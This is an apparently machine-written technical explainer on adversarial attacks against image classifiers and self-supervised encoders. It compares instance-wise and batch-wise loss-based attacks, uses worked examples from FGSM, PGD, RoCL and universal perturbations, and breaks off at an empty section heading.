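# Batch-wise loss-based adversarial attacks and how they differ from instance-wise attacks

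## Adversarial examples, encoders and contrastive losses

An adversarial attack makes a small, deliberate change to a machine-learning model's input to raise a loss. The loss is the number that training drives down; for an image classifier, it is high when the network gives the correct class a low probability. In an instance-wise attack, the attacker perturbs each input using a loss that includes no other perturbed input. In a batch-wise attack, the attacker perturbs several inputs by following the gradient of one loss defined on all of them, so the best change to one input may depend on the changes to the others. *Robustness of Unsupervised Representation Learning without Labels* (Petrov and Kwiatkowska, 2022) gives a single definition that covers both kinds. Much of the work on batch-wise attacks concerns encoders, networks that turn an input into a vector for later use, because a common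 way of training an encoder already compares the images in a batch with one another.

### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

An adversarial example is an input that differs only slightly from an ordinary one but that a model gets wrong, often with high confidence. If $x$ is the ordinary input, the adversarial example is $x+\delta$, where $\delta$ is the perturbation. The perturbation budget is the largest change the attacker may make. For images it is usually a bound $\epsilon$ on the maximum norm, $\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$, which means that no pixel value may change by more than $\epsilon$. The allowed inputs form a cube centred on $x$, called the maximum-norm ball of radius $\epsilon$.

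Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, justified using the maximum norm by the precision of digital images. An 8-bit image discards everything below 1/255 of its range, so a classifier should not respond to smaller changes. Perturbation budgets in experiments are often well above this level, and the maximum norm only roughly measures what a person would notice. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used the norm to define the attacker's power formally and left richer measures of perceptual similarity to future research.

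Such small changes can do so much damage because their effects add up across many input values. Take a single linear unit with weights $w$. Its output on the perturbed input $x + \delta$ is $w^\top x + w^\top \delta$, and the attacker maximises the second term by moving every input value by $\epsilon$ in the direction of the sign of its weight. With $n$ input values and an average weight magnitude of $m$, the output grows by $\epsilon m n$. A 32-by-32 colour image has 3,072 input values, so with $m = 0.1$ and $\epsilon = 0.03$ the output grows by about 9.2. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks are close enough to linear for the same thing to happen in them.

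### FGSM and PGD

That argument leads directly to the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). Let $L(\theta, x, y)$ be the classification loss of a network with parameters $\theta$ on input $x$ with true label $y$. The attack is one step:

$$\hat{x} = x + \epsilon \,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

The sign appears because the budget limits each pixel separately. Near $x$, the loss changes by roughly $g^\top\delta$, where $g$ is the gradient. This is a sum of terms $g_i\delta_i$, one for each pixel. Each $\delta_i$ can lie between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$, so each term is largest at one of the two ends, and the sign of $g_i$ determines which. The size of $g_i$ doesn't matter, so a pixel with a gradient of 0.001 moves as far as one with a gradient of 10.

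For logistic regression, this step is the strongest attack possible within the budget. For a deep network, it extrapolates from the slope at one point, and *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) describes FGSM as designed for speed rather than optimality. Goodfellow and colleagues still used it to raise the error of two undefended models on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1. With $\epsilon = 0.25$, the error reached 99.9% for a shallow classifier and 89.4% for a deeper "maxout" network.

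Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step with a smaller size $\alpha$ and computes a new gradient each time:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x,\epsilon}\big(x^{t} + \alpha \,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_{x} L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\big)$$

The projection $\Pi_{x,\epsilon}$ brings the result back into the ball around the original $x$. In the maximum norm, it clips each pixel to within $\epsilon$ of its original value. If a pixel starts at 0.50, with $\epsilon = 0.03$ and $\alpha = 0.02$, two upward steps take it to 0.54 and the projection returns it to 0.53. Implementations also clip values to the valid pixel range.

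PGD usually starts at a random point in the ball instead of at $x$. The loss of a deep network has many local maxima within the ball, and the starting point affects which one the attack reaches. To test how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starts on each of several images. The maxima they found were far apart, but their loss values clustered tightly, with no outliers. From this they conjectured that an attacker with access only to gradients will not do much better than PGD. They did not rule out isolated, higher maxima that gradient methods fail to reach.

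Both attacks as written are untargeted, meaning that the attacker wants any wrong answer and increases the loss on the true label $y$. For a targeted attack, the attacker chooses a wrong class $t$ in advance, replaces $y$ with $t$, and changes the plus sign before the step to a minus to lower the network's loss on $t$.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training uses these attacks as a defence. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a min-max problem:

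$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big( \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \Big)$$

The inner maximisation is the attack, and the outer minimisation is ordinary training on the attacked inputs. In practice, each training step perturbs the images in a mini-batch (a small group of samples) against the current network, then updates the parameters on the perturbed images. Because the maximum is inside the average over the data, each image gets its own perturbation from a loss that contains only that image. This standard form is therefore instance-wise, even though the computer processes the images in batches.

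The strength of the inner attack strongly affects how robust the trained network is. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained a maxout network on an equal mixture of the clean loss and the FGSM loss, its error on FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues later found that, for large budgets, networks trained on FGSM examples overfit to them and have no robustness to PGD. They trained their own network for CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) against seven PGD steps with a budget of 8 on the 0-to-255 pixel scale. It classified 87.3% of clean images correctly, 56.1% under FGSM and 45.8% under PGD with 20 steps. These are early figures, but the ten-point gap between two attacks on the same network is a reason to check which attack produced any robustness figure.

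### Encoders and attacks without labels

An encoder $f$ maps an input to a vector, called its representation or embedding. In most of their experiments in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020) used an encoder that turns a photograph into 2,048 numbers. A user with a particular task then adds a small classifier on top of the trained encoder or fine-tunes the whole network. *When Softmax Fails at the Top* (2026) describes this two-stage procedure as standard, with labels used only in the second stage.

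The first stage leaves out labels because they are expensive, while unlabelled data is plentiful, and because training on them narrows what the network retains. In *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018) pointed out that features trained for image classification can lack information about colour or number, which a captioning system would need. Training without labels reduces accuracy surprisingly little. Chen and colleagues trained an encoder without labels on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, then fitted a linear classifier to its frozen representations. It reached 76.5% accuracy, matching a standard ResNet-50 network trained with labels from the start.

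FGSM and PGD cannot be applied to an encoder unchanged, because both formulas use the label $y$. An encoder outputs an embedding rather than a class, so the attacker has no correct-class probability to lower and no change of class to count as success. The attacker can attach a classifier trained on labels and attack the two together, but the result then depends on that classifier and its task. Petrov and Kwiatkowska add that labels can be incomplete or misleading.

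The attacker may also not know the classifier. Petrov and Kwiatkowska describe an impersonation attack on a private classifier built on a public encoder. The attacker perturbs a picture of a cat until its representation is close to that of a chosen picture of a dog. The classifier receives only the representation, so it labels the picture "dog". The attacker doesn't need to query the classifier, but does need a loss on representations, such as the distance between two of them. Another candidate is the loss used to train the encoder, which is often a contrastive loss.

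### The contrastive loss

A contrastive loss is low when two views of one input lie close together and views of different inputs lie far apart. In SimCLR, the method of Chen and colleagues, training starts from $N$ images and makes two randomly altered copies of each by cropping, colour distortion and blurring. This gives $2N$ views. Two views of the same image form a positive pair, and two views of different images form a negative pair. The encoder and a small extra network, which the user discards after training, turn view $i$ into a vector $z_i$. For a positive pair $(i,j)$ the loss is

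$$\ell_{i,j} = -\log \frac{\exp(\operatorname{sim}(z_i, z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(\operatorname{sim}(z_i, z_k)/\tau)}$$

where $\operatorname{sim}$ is the cosine of the angle between two vectors and the sum runs over all the other $2N-1$ views. One of these is the positive partner and the remaining $2(N-1)$ are negatives. The batch loss is the average of $\ell_{i,j}$ over all positive pairs, taken in both orders. Chen and colleagues called it NT-Xent, for normalised temperature-scaled cross-entropy. It is a close relative of the InfoNCE loss of van den Oord and colleagues, the cross-entropy of picking the one positive out of a set of samples. The exact definitions differ, but, as *Temperature-Free Loss Function for Contrastive Learning* (2025) notes, the current literature usually calls NT-Xent "InfoNCE" as well.

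A batch of two images is enough to see how it works. Call the views of the first image $a_1$ and $a_2$ and those of the second $b_1$ and $b_2$. Suppose that their vectors lie in a plane at angles of 0, 30, 90 and 120 degrees, and let $\tau = 0.5$. For $a_1$, the positive partner contributes $\exp(0.866/0.5) = 5.65$, while the negatives contribute $\exp(0) = 1$ and $\exp(-0.5/0.5) = 0.37$. The loss is $-\log(5.65/7.02) = 0.217$. The other three terms follow in the same way:

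| View | Similarity to its positive | Similarities to its two negatives | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ | 0.866 | 0 and −0.5 | 0.217 |
| $a_2$ | 0.866 | 0.5 and 0 | 0.506 |
| $b_1$ | 0.866 | 0 and 0.5 | 0.506 |
| $b_2$ | 0.866 | −0.5 and 0 | 0.217 |

The batch loss is the average, 0.361. Rotating $b_1$ from 90 to 60 degrees while keeping the other three vectors fixed doubles the loss for $a_1$ to 0.436, although neither view of the first image has changed.

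A lower temperature $\tau$ gives the nearest negatives more weight relative to the others. In the denominator for $a_2$, $b_1$ accounts for 73% of the two negatives' total at $\tau = 0.5$ and over 99% at $\tau = 0.1$.

Some contrastive methods take their negatives from outside the current batch. According to *When Better Features Mean Greater Risks* (2025), the first version of the MoCo encoder compared each image with a stored dictionary of vectors from earlier batches, while the third version uses the other samples in the mini-batch.

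Ho and Vasconcelos (2020), in *Contrastive Learning with Adversarial Examples*, observed that the classical definition of an attack does not apply to contrastive training, since the loss takes pairs rather than single examples. They therefore interpreted the loss as a classification loss. Each image in the batch is its own class, the vector of one view (divided by $\tau$) serves as the weights of that class, and the other view is the example to classify. An attacker can then take the gradient of this cross-entropy and use FGSM as before, without any human-made label.

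### Batch normalisation

Samples can also affect one another inside the network, before any loss comes into play. Batch normalisation, which Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, introduced to speed up training, rescales each internal activation $h_i$ by the mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ of that activation over the mini-batch:

$$h_i' = \gamma\,\frac{h_i - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + c}} + \beta$$

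Here $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned numbers and $c$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose three samples have activations of 1, 2 and 3. Ignoring $\gamma$, $\beta$ and $c$, the second sample's activation is normalized to 0. If the third sample's activation rises to 6, the second is normalized to −0.46, although its own input has not changed. In contrastive training, this dependence between samples can let a network pick out positive pairs from the batch statistics without learning useful representations. To counter this, Chen and colleagues computed the statistics across all processors, while *Momentum Contrast for Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning* (2019), the original MoCo paper, shuffled samples between processors.

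In evaluation mode, each output depends only on its own input, because the network uses a fixed mean and variance estimated during training. The exception, according to PyTorch's documentation, is a layer that keeps no running estimates, which still uses batch statistics in evaluation mode. Anyone computing an attack therefore has to choose the mode first, because in training mode, perturbing one image can shift the outputs for all the others, even under a loss that scores each image separately.

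## One definition for both kinds of attack, and what it means to couple samples

Petrov and Kwiatkowska give one definition for both kinds of attack. They rewrite FGSM and PGD so that the methods need no label, then let the attacker increase any differentiable loss on one input or a batch. An attack is batch-wise if its loss takes a batch, which includes attacks where no image affects another's perturbation. Deciding whether a loss couples the images therefore requires a separate test.

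### Replacing the class loss with a distance

The attacker has an encoder $f$, can compute its outputs and gradients, and uses a function $d$, called a divergence, to measure how far apart two representations are. Petrov and Kwiatkowska require only that $d$ is never negative and is zero only when the two representations are equal. Euclidean distance qualifies, and so does the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares two probability distributions and can give a different value when their order is swapped.

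The untargeted version of their unsupervised FGSM, or U-FGSM, moves the input so that its representation drifts away from where it was:

$$\hat{x} = \operatorname{clip}\big(x + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x\, d(f(x), f(x+\eta)))\big)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, clip keeps every pixel between 0 and 1, and $\eta$ is a small perturbation that gives the attack a starting direction. Without $\eta$, the attack would compare $f(x)$ with itself. The distance would be zero, its minimum, so a smooth $d$ such as the squared Euclidean distance would have a gradient of zero and no pixel would change. The attacker must also hold $f(x+\eta)$ constant while differentiating. For a linear encoder $f(x) = Wx$, the difference $f(x) - f(x+\eta)$ equals $-W\eta$ for every $x$, so differentiating through both terms would again give a gradient of zero.

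The targeted version moves image $x_i$ towards the representation of another image $x_j$:

$$\hat{x}_i^{\to j} = \operatorname{clip}\big(x_i - \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_{x_i} d(f(x_i), f(x_j)))\big)$$

In a small example, an image has two pixels and the encoder outputs their sum and their difference. The starting image (0.5, 0.5) has the representation (1, 0), and the target image (0.9, 0.3) has the representation (1.2, 0.6), at a distance of 0.632. The gradient of the squared distance with respect to the starting pixels is (−1.6, 0.8). The attack moves each pixel by $\alpha = 0.03$ against the sign of its gradient, which raises the first to 0.53 and lowers the second to 0.47. The new representation is (1, 0.06), and the distance falls by 9% to 0.576. This step needs no label or classifier. Repeating such steps gives the impersonation attack in which a picture of a cat passes for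 a picture of a dog.

U-PGD, the iterative form, is PGD with a distance in place of the classification loss. If $\hat{x}_u$ is the image after $u$ steps, the next step follows the sign of the gradient of $d(f(\hat{x}_u), f(x))$, the distance between the representations of the perturbed and clean images. PGD's random start makes $\eta$ unnecessary. In a targeted attack, each step instead reduces the distance to $f(x_j)$.

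Several earlier methods are U-PGD with a particular choice of $d$. According to Petrov and Kwiatkowska, choosing the Kullback–Leibler divergence gives the attack that Alayrac and colleagues used in 2019 for adversarial training on unlabelled data. Cemgil and colleagues attacked variational autoencoders, whose encoders output the mean and spread of a normal distribution instead of a single vector. For $d$, they used the Wasserstein distance between the clean and perturbed distributions, which is roughly how much probability must be moved, and how far, to turn one into the other.

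### From distances to arbitrary losses

Nothing in these updates depends on $d$ being a distance. Petrov and Kwiatkowska replace it with a general loss $\mathcal{L}(f, x)$ and call the result an instance-wise loss-based attack:

$$\hat{x} = \operatorname{clip}\big(x + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(f, x))\big)$$

In the repeated version, the loss takes both the original input $x$ and its current perturbed form $\hat{x}_u$, because some losses compare the two. The older attacks then differ only in the loss they use. A targeted attack needs no separate rule, because lowering a loss is the same as raising its negative. In the first two rows below, $f$ is a classifier and $L_{\text{cl}}$ is its classification loss.

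| Attack | Loss that the attacker increases |
|---|---|
| Untargeted PGD, true class $y$ | $L_{\text{cl}}(f(\hat{x}_u), y)$ |
| Targeted PGD, chosen class $t$ | $-L_{\text{cl}}(f(\hat{x}_u), t)$ |
| Untargeted U-PGD | $d(f(\hat{x}_u), f(x))$ |
| Targeted U-PGD, chosen image $x_j$ | $-d(f(\hat{x}_u), f(x_j))$ |

For a batch-wise attack, let $X = [x_1, \dots, x_N]$ be a batch of $N$ inputs. The loss $\bar{\mathcal{L}}(f, X)$ takes the whole batch and returns a single number. The one-step attack is

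$$\hat{X} = \operatorname{clip}\big(X + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_X \bar{\mathcal{L}}(f, X))\big)$$

The gradient $\nabla_X$ is a stack of $N$ blocks, and block $i$ holds the derivatives with respect to the pixels of $x_i$. The repeated version follows the pattern of PGD:

$$\hat{X}_{u+1} = \operatorname{clip}\big(\Pi_{X,\epsilon}[\hat{X}_u + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_{\hat{X}_u} \bar{\mathcal{L}}(f, X, \hat{X}_u))]\big)$$

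where the projection returns each input to the ball around its own original.

In both definitions, $f$ is a function of one input, so the representation of $x_i$ depends on $x_i$ alone, and any interaction between inputs has to come from $\bar{\mathcal{L}}$. The definitions therefore exclude networks that run batch normalisation in training mode.

### Why the batch-wise class contains every attack

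FGSM and U-FGSM are special cases of the instance-wise loss-based FGSM, which is a special case of the batch-wise loss-based FGSM. The same holds for PGD and for the basic iterative method (BIM), which is PGD without the random start.

Petrov and Kwiatkowska prove the last inclusion by taking $N = 1$: a batch of one image is still a batch. It also holds for larger batches. Let the batch loss be a sum,

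$$\bar{\mathcal{L}}(f, X) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}(f, x_i)$$

Only one term contains $x_i$, so block $i$ of the gradient is $\nabla_{x_i}\mathcal{L}(f, x_i)$, the same gradient an attack on that image alone would use. The batch update therefore produces the same $N$ images as $N$ separate attacks. Averaging the losses instead of summing them also gives these images, because dividing by $N$ does not change the sign of any gradient entry.

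The definition therefore allows interactions between inputs but doesn't require them, so it covers many more attacks than the interesting ones, in which inputs do interact. For example, PGD on 128 photographs with the average classification loss is a batch-wise attack under the definition, even though each photograph gets the perturbation it would get alone. The paper covers both cases, motivating batch-wise attacks by the interactions between inputs and then describing the extension as "independently attacking all inputs".

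### A test for coupling

Fix the clean images and treat the batch loss as a function of the perturbations $\delta_1, \dots, \delta_N$. The loss couples inputs $i$ and $j$ if the gradient for input $i$ changes when the perturbation of input $j$ changes. In terms of derivatives, coupling means that

$$\frac{\partial^2 \bar{\mathcal{L}}}{\partial \delta_i\, \partial \delta_j} \neq 0$$

somewhere within the budget. If the loss is a sum of terms with one perturbation each, this mixed derivative is zero. Calculus Subwiki's *Additively separable function* gives the general rule: each first derivative of such a function depends only on its own variable.

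The test also needs the converse, that a loss without coupling is always such a sum. Take two inputs, and suppose that the gradient for $\delta_1$ is the same for every $\delta_2$. Moving $\delta_1$ from zero to its final value changes the loss by the integral of that gradient along the way. The integral is the same whatever $\delta_2$ is, so

$$\bar{\mathcal{L}}(\delta_1, \delta_2) - \bar{\mathcal{L}}(0, \delta_2) = \bar{\mathcal{L}}(\delta_1, 0) - \bar{\mathcal{L}}(0, 0)$$

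Moving $\bar{\mathcal{L}}(0,\delta_2)$ to the right-hand side gives a function of $\delta_1$ plus a function of $\delta_2$, as required. With more than two inputs, repeating the argument separates them one at a time.

This equation also gives a practical check that needs four evaluations of the loss and no second derivatives. Compute the loss with both perturbations, with each one alone and with neither. If

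$$\bar{\mathcal{L}}(\delta_1, \delta_2) - \bar{\mathcal{L}}(\delta_1, 0) - \bar{\mathcal{L}}(0, \delta_2) + \bar{\mathcal{L}}(0, 0)$$

is not zero, the inputs are coupled. A result of zero for one pair of perturbations proves little, so the check should cover several pairs. Any random cropping or dropout has to stay the same across the four evaluations, or the noise will look like coupling. Because the check runs the complete network, it also picks up coupling through batch normalisation, which the formula for the loss doesn't reveal.

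A separable loss passes the test because it is a sum of terms, each containing the perturbation of only one input. A fixed-companion loss also passes, though less obviously, because its term for $x_i$ uses other images in the batch, the companion samples, only in their clean form. The gradient for $x_i$ therefore depends on which images are its companions but not on how the attack perturbs them. A jointly coupled loss fails because the perturbations of different inputs appear in the same term and cannot be separated, so the gradient for $x_i$ depends on the current perturbations of its companions.

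A separable loss guarantees that a sample's best perturbation doesn't depend on its companions' perturbations. With a jointly coupled loss, it can depend on them but doesn't have to. Let $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ be single numbers between −1 and 1. If the loss is $\delta_1\delta_2$, the best $\delta_1$ is 1 when $\delta_2$ is positive and −1 when it is negative. If the loss is $(2+\delta_1)(2+\delta_2)$, the best $\delta_1$ is always 1, although the mixed derivative is 1 in both cases.

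### A second sample that stays fixed

The hard case for this classification is an attack whose name suggests one thing and whose formula suggests another. Kim, Tack and Hwang (2020), in *Adversarial Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning*, called their attack "instance-wise", yet its loss contains other images. They take a positive pair, perturb one of the two views with PGD, and raise its contrastive loss against the other view and a set of negatives. Petrov and Kwiatkowska write the loss with one negative:

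$$\mathcal{L}(f, x, \hat{x}_u) = -\log \frac{\exp(f(\hat{x}_u)^\top f(\kappa(x))/\tau)}{\exp(f(\hat{x}_u)^\top f(\kappa(x))/\tau) + \exp(f(\hat{x}_u)^\top f(\sigma(x))/\tau)}$$

where $\kappa(x)$ is another view of the same image and $\sigma(x)$ is a different image. Only $\hat{x}_u$ carries a perturbation, so this is a fixed-companion loss, and the attack is instance-wise in the sense used here.

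Kim and colleagues used "instance-wise" differently, to describe an attack that makes the network confuse one individual image, or instance, with another. They contrasted it with "class-wise" attacks, which use a label to push an image out of its class. A later paper, *Adversarial Contrastive Learning via Asymmetric InfoNCE*, also uses the term loosely, applying it to a family of methods that add a perturbed image as an extra positive for the same instance.

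An example with two images shows how a fixed companion steers the attack. Suppose that their embeddings have length 1 and lie at 0 and 60 degrees, with $\tau = 0.5$, the value that Kim and colleagues used. The two views of the first image start out identical. The attacker turns one of them to an angle $\varphi$, while the other view stays at 0 and the companion at 60 degrees. The loss simplifies to

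$$\ell(\varphi) = \log\Big(1 + \exp\frac{\cos(60^\circ - \varphi) - \cos\varphi}{\tau}\Big)$$

and its derivative, with angles in radians, is

$$\ell'(\varphi) = p\,\frac{\sin(60^\circ - \varphi) + \sin\varphi}{\tau}$$

Here $p$ is the companion's share of the denominator, which starts at $e^{1}/(e^{2}+e^{1}) = 0.269$. The positive pair contributes $\sin\varphi$, which is zero at the start because the similarity of two identical views is at its maximum, where the slope is zero. (U-FGSM needs $\eta$ to move away from the same point.) The companion contributes $\sin 60^\circ = 0.866$, so the derivative is $0.269 \times 0.866 / 0.5 = 0.466$, and the loss rises as the view turns towards the companion. With the companion at −60 degrees, the derivative is −0.466 and the attacker turns the view the other way.

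In practice, the two views are different random alterations of the same sample, so the positive pair also contributes to the gradient. If the clean view lies at −20 degrees and the perturbed view starts at 0, the direction of the perturbation still depends on the companion. The derivative is 0.709 with the companion at 60 degrees and −0.307 with the companion at −60.

Suppose an attack now moves the second image's perturbed view from 60 to 50 degrees. The loss of Kim and colleagues uses the clean companion at 60 degrees, so the derivative for the first image remains 0.466. If the loss used the perturbed companion instead, the derivative would rise to 0.503 and the loss would be jointly coupled. The derivative would still have the same sign, however, so an FGSM step would go in the same direction.

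With a third image in the batch, the best direction for the first image can depend entirely on how the attack has perturbed another image. If the two companions are at 60 and −60 degrees and both views of the first image are again at 0, the companions' pulls cancel and the derivative is zero. The derivative becomes 0.061 if the attack has moved the upper companion to 50 degrees, and −0.061 if it has instead moved the lower one to −50.

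The four-evaluation check also gives an idea of how strong coupling is in a less finely balanced case. Suppose two images each have a perturbed view that serves as the negative for the other image, and their two losses are added. The total starts at 0.627. Turning either view 10 degrees towards the other raises it to 0.807, and turning both raises it to 0.996. The check gives 0.009, about 2% of the total gain of 0.370. The loss is jointly coupled, but two attackers who ignored each other would make the same moves. Each would expect a gain of 0.180, and their combined gain would be slightly more than the sum of the two.

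### What the companions contributed in RoCL

Kim and colleagues built their attack for adversarial training without labels, in a method called RoCL (robust contrastive learning). Each attack takes seven steps within a budget of 8/255. The perturbed image becomes a second positive, so training pulls it back towards the clean views. To test the encoder on CIFAR-10, they froze it, fitted a linear classifier with labels and attacked the combined model with PGD. Accuracy fell from 91.3% to 0.6% with an encoder trained with plain SimCLR, and from 83.7% to 40.3% with RoCL's encoder. RoCL's accuracy under attack was not far below the 44.5% of a network with supervised adversarial training.

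Their experiments also bear on whether the companions helped. They replaced the contrastive loss in the attack with losses that compare only the two views of one image, and trained a new encoder each time:

| Loss used in the attack | Clean accuracy | Accuracy at 8/255 | Accuracy at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive loss | 83.7% | 40.3% | 9.6% |
| Mean squared error | 88.4% | 40.1% | 7.9% |
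| Manhattan distance | 84.4% | 21.1% | 1.7% |
| Cosine similarity | 73.5% | 9.3% | 0.1% |

Kim and colleagues concluded that the contrastive loss was the most effective. But at the budget used in training, mean squared error, which uses no companions, came within 0.2 points of it and gave higher accuracy on clean images. The choice of distance mattered far more than the presence of negatives. Larger batches, which supply more companions, didn't consistently help either. In shorter runs, accuracy under attack was 38.1% with batches of 512 and 35.0% with 1,024. Batch size also affects the training itself, so this comparison doesn't isolate the attack's effect.

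The contrastive attack did better in a transfer experiment, in which Kim and colleagues generated attack images on the RoCL encoder and gave them to the network with supervised adversarial training. Images from the contrastive attack lowered its accuracy to 47.3%, while images from PGD with labels lowered it only to 69.8%. But when the perturbation budget was doubled to 16/255, accuracy under the contrastive attack was still 47.4%. If the perturbations were causing the damage, a larger budget should have lowered accuracy further. The attack starts from randomly cropped and recoloured copies, and these changes may account for part of the drop.

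*Effective Targeted Attacks for Adversarial Self-Supervised Learning* (Kim, Ha and colleagues, 2023) reports that untargeted attacks, which increase the self-supervised training loss, often produce ineffective adversarial images, and proposes targeted attacks instead.

### Applying the test to attacks labelled batch-wise

RoCL's algorithm loops over the images and perturbs each one against unperturbed negatives. A faster implementation might perturb the whole mini-batch at once and take the negatives from its current, perturbed state. The loss would then be jointly coupled, even though the written formula would be the same. Classifying an attack therefore requires checking whether the code uses clean or perturbed versions of the other samples in the loss.

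The attacks that Petrov and Kwiatkowska list as batch-wise also differ in whether they are jointly coupled. CLAE, the attack of Ho and Vasconcelos, is jointly coupled because each perturbation enters the denominator for every image in the batch. AdvCL, which also uses the high-frequency part of each image, is a fixed-companion loss according to Petrov and Kwiatkowska's formula, which has only clean views in the denominators. ACL was introduced by Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2020) in *Robust Pre-Training by Adversarial Contrastive Learning*. The framework classifies its variant with one perturbed view per image as instance-wise and its variants with two as batch-wise, but the number of perturbed views does not determine whether different images interact.

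The batch-wise attack that Petrov and Kwiatkowska ran on MoCo v2 raises the encoder's training loss. In their pseudocode, this loss compares each image with an unperturbed second view of it and with a queue of stored vectors from earlier batches. Neither contains the current perturbation of any other image. The loss is therefore separable, and attacking the images one by one would give the same result, apart from random starts and any effect of batch normalisation. The gains they measured from training on this attack can show that one loss works better than another, but not that coupling samples helps.

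### When separate attacks are already optimal

Suppose that an attacker wants a victim, such as a classifier, to fail on $N$ inputs. Let $s_i$ be the success on input $i$: 1 if the victim gets it wrong and 0 otherwise, or a graded score such as the classification loss. Four premises are enough to make a coupled loss unnecessary:

1. The victim treats inputs separately, so $s_i$ depends on $x_i + \delta_i$ and on no other perturbed input.
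2. The total success is the sum of the $s_i$.
3. Each input has its own budget, which the other perturbations do not use up.
4. Each input has its own perturbation, which the attacker may choose freely.

Under these premises,

$$\max_{\delta_1,\dots,\delta_N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i(\delta_i) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_{\delta_i} s_i(\delta_i)$$

Premises 1 and 2 let us write the total as the left-hand side. It can't exceed the right-hand side, because no term can exceed its own maximum. The attacker reaches that bound by solving the $N$ problems separately and applying all the solutions together. Premises 3 and 4 allow this combination, and premise 1 ensures that each solution still maximises its own term when the other inputs change too. Therefore, $N$ separate maximisations are optimal.

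For such an attacker, a jointly coupled loss can only be a surrogate for the success the attacker wants, and it can push the attack in the wrong direction. In the example with three images, suppose the companion at −60 degrees belongs to the same class as the first image and the companion at 60 degrees belongs to another. If the attack has moved the same-class companion to −50 degrees, the coupled loss turns the first image downwards, towards its own class. An attacker who could maximise the classification loss directly would turn it upwards.

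An attacker who doesn't know the classifier may still need a surrogate, but that alone isn't a reason to couple samples. If the attacker assigns probabilities to the classifiers that might be in use, the expected total success is still the sum of the expected successes on each input, even though the same classifier will process all of them. The objective therefore decomposes by input as before. Other images may still provide information about where other classes lie, and a fixed-companion loss can use clean versions of them for this.

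Adversarial training of an encoder, by contrast, looks for images on which the encoder's own loss is high. If that loss is contrastive, a single term can depend on several perturbations, so premise 2 fails and the coupled loss is itself the objective. Ho and Vasconcelos trained an encoder this way because they wanted harder positive and negative pairs for learning better representations. They did not set out to make the encoder robust.

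The other premises can also fail. Premise 1 fails if the victim normalises its activations over the batch it receives. Premise 3 fails if the attacker has one budget for the whole batch. If that budget is 0.03 and three images require 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03, the attacker can defeat either the first two or only the third. Attacking each image separately would not reveal this trade-off.

Premise 2 is stricter than it needs to be. Separate attacks are optimal for any total that never falls when one $s_i$ rises, including when the attacker wins only if the model fails on every input. They can be suboptimal when the goal is a relation between inputs. Petrov and Kwiatkowska describe a case where two different images are each perturbed so that they end up with the same representation. Whether the representations match depends on both perturbations, and neither image has its own success score.

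Premise 4 fails for a universal perturbation, a single perturbation that the attacker adds to many images. In *Downstream-agnostic Adversarial Examples* (2023), for instance, a generator produces one noise pattern for a whole set of images to move their representations away from the clean ones. Two linear units with weights 1 and −1 show how the images can conflict. If the attacker perturbs each input separately, adding $\epsilon$ to the first and subtracting $\epsilon$ from the second raises the total output by $2\epsilon$. A shared $\delta$ changes the outputs by $\delta$ and $-\delta$, so the total gain is always zero. The images therefore constrain one another even though no term of the loss contains more than one of them.

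## Attacks that use many samples without a coupled loss

A universal perturbation links images through the pattern they share, even when the loss is a plain average. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization*, write the usual objective as

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(f(x_i + \delta), y_i)$$

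This attack would be PGD on a batch if each image had its own $\delta_i$. Because the images share one $\delta$, the attack does not fit Petrov and Kwiatkowska's batch-wise update, which moves each input by its own block of the gradient.

In code, an attack that shares one perturbation across images can differ from a set of independent attacks by the shape of a single array. *Multi-attacks* (Fort, 2023) stores the perturbation with a first dimension of 1, so the software adds the same pattern to every image. If that dimension were $n$, the number of images, the same loss would produce $n$ independent attacks.

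### How images conflict over a shared perturbation

The gradient for the shared perturbation is the average of the gradients for the individual images:

$$\nabla_\delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i, \qquad g_i = \nabla_\delta L(f(x_i+\delta), y_i)$$

Suppose two images of three pixels have the loss gradients $g_1 = (0.8, 0.3, -0.1)$ and $g_2 = (-0.8, 0.1, -0.4)$. The first pixel has the largest entry in both gradients, but the two entries cancel, so the sum is $(0, 0.4, -0.5)$. To first order, separate sign steps of size $\epsilon$ would raise the total loss by $1.2\epsilon + 1.3\epsilon = 2.5\epsilon$, while a shared step would raise it by only $0.9\epsilon$.

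Partial cancellation can favour one image. If the first entry of $g_2$ is −0.5 instead, the sum is $(0.3, 0.4, -0.5)$ and the shared step raises the first pixel. The first image then gains $1.2\epsilon$, as much as it would alone, while the second gains nothing.

An attack may still succeed on every image despite such conflicts. If the $n$ gradients are linearly independent, some direction raises all $n$ losses at once, to first order. A 224-by-224 colour image has 150,528 input values, so hundreds of gradients can be linearly independent. However, the perturbation may have to be large, and following the average gradient doesn't guarantee that every image's loss rises.

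### Many images with different target classes

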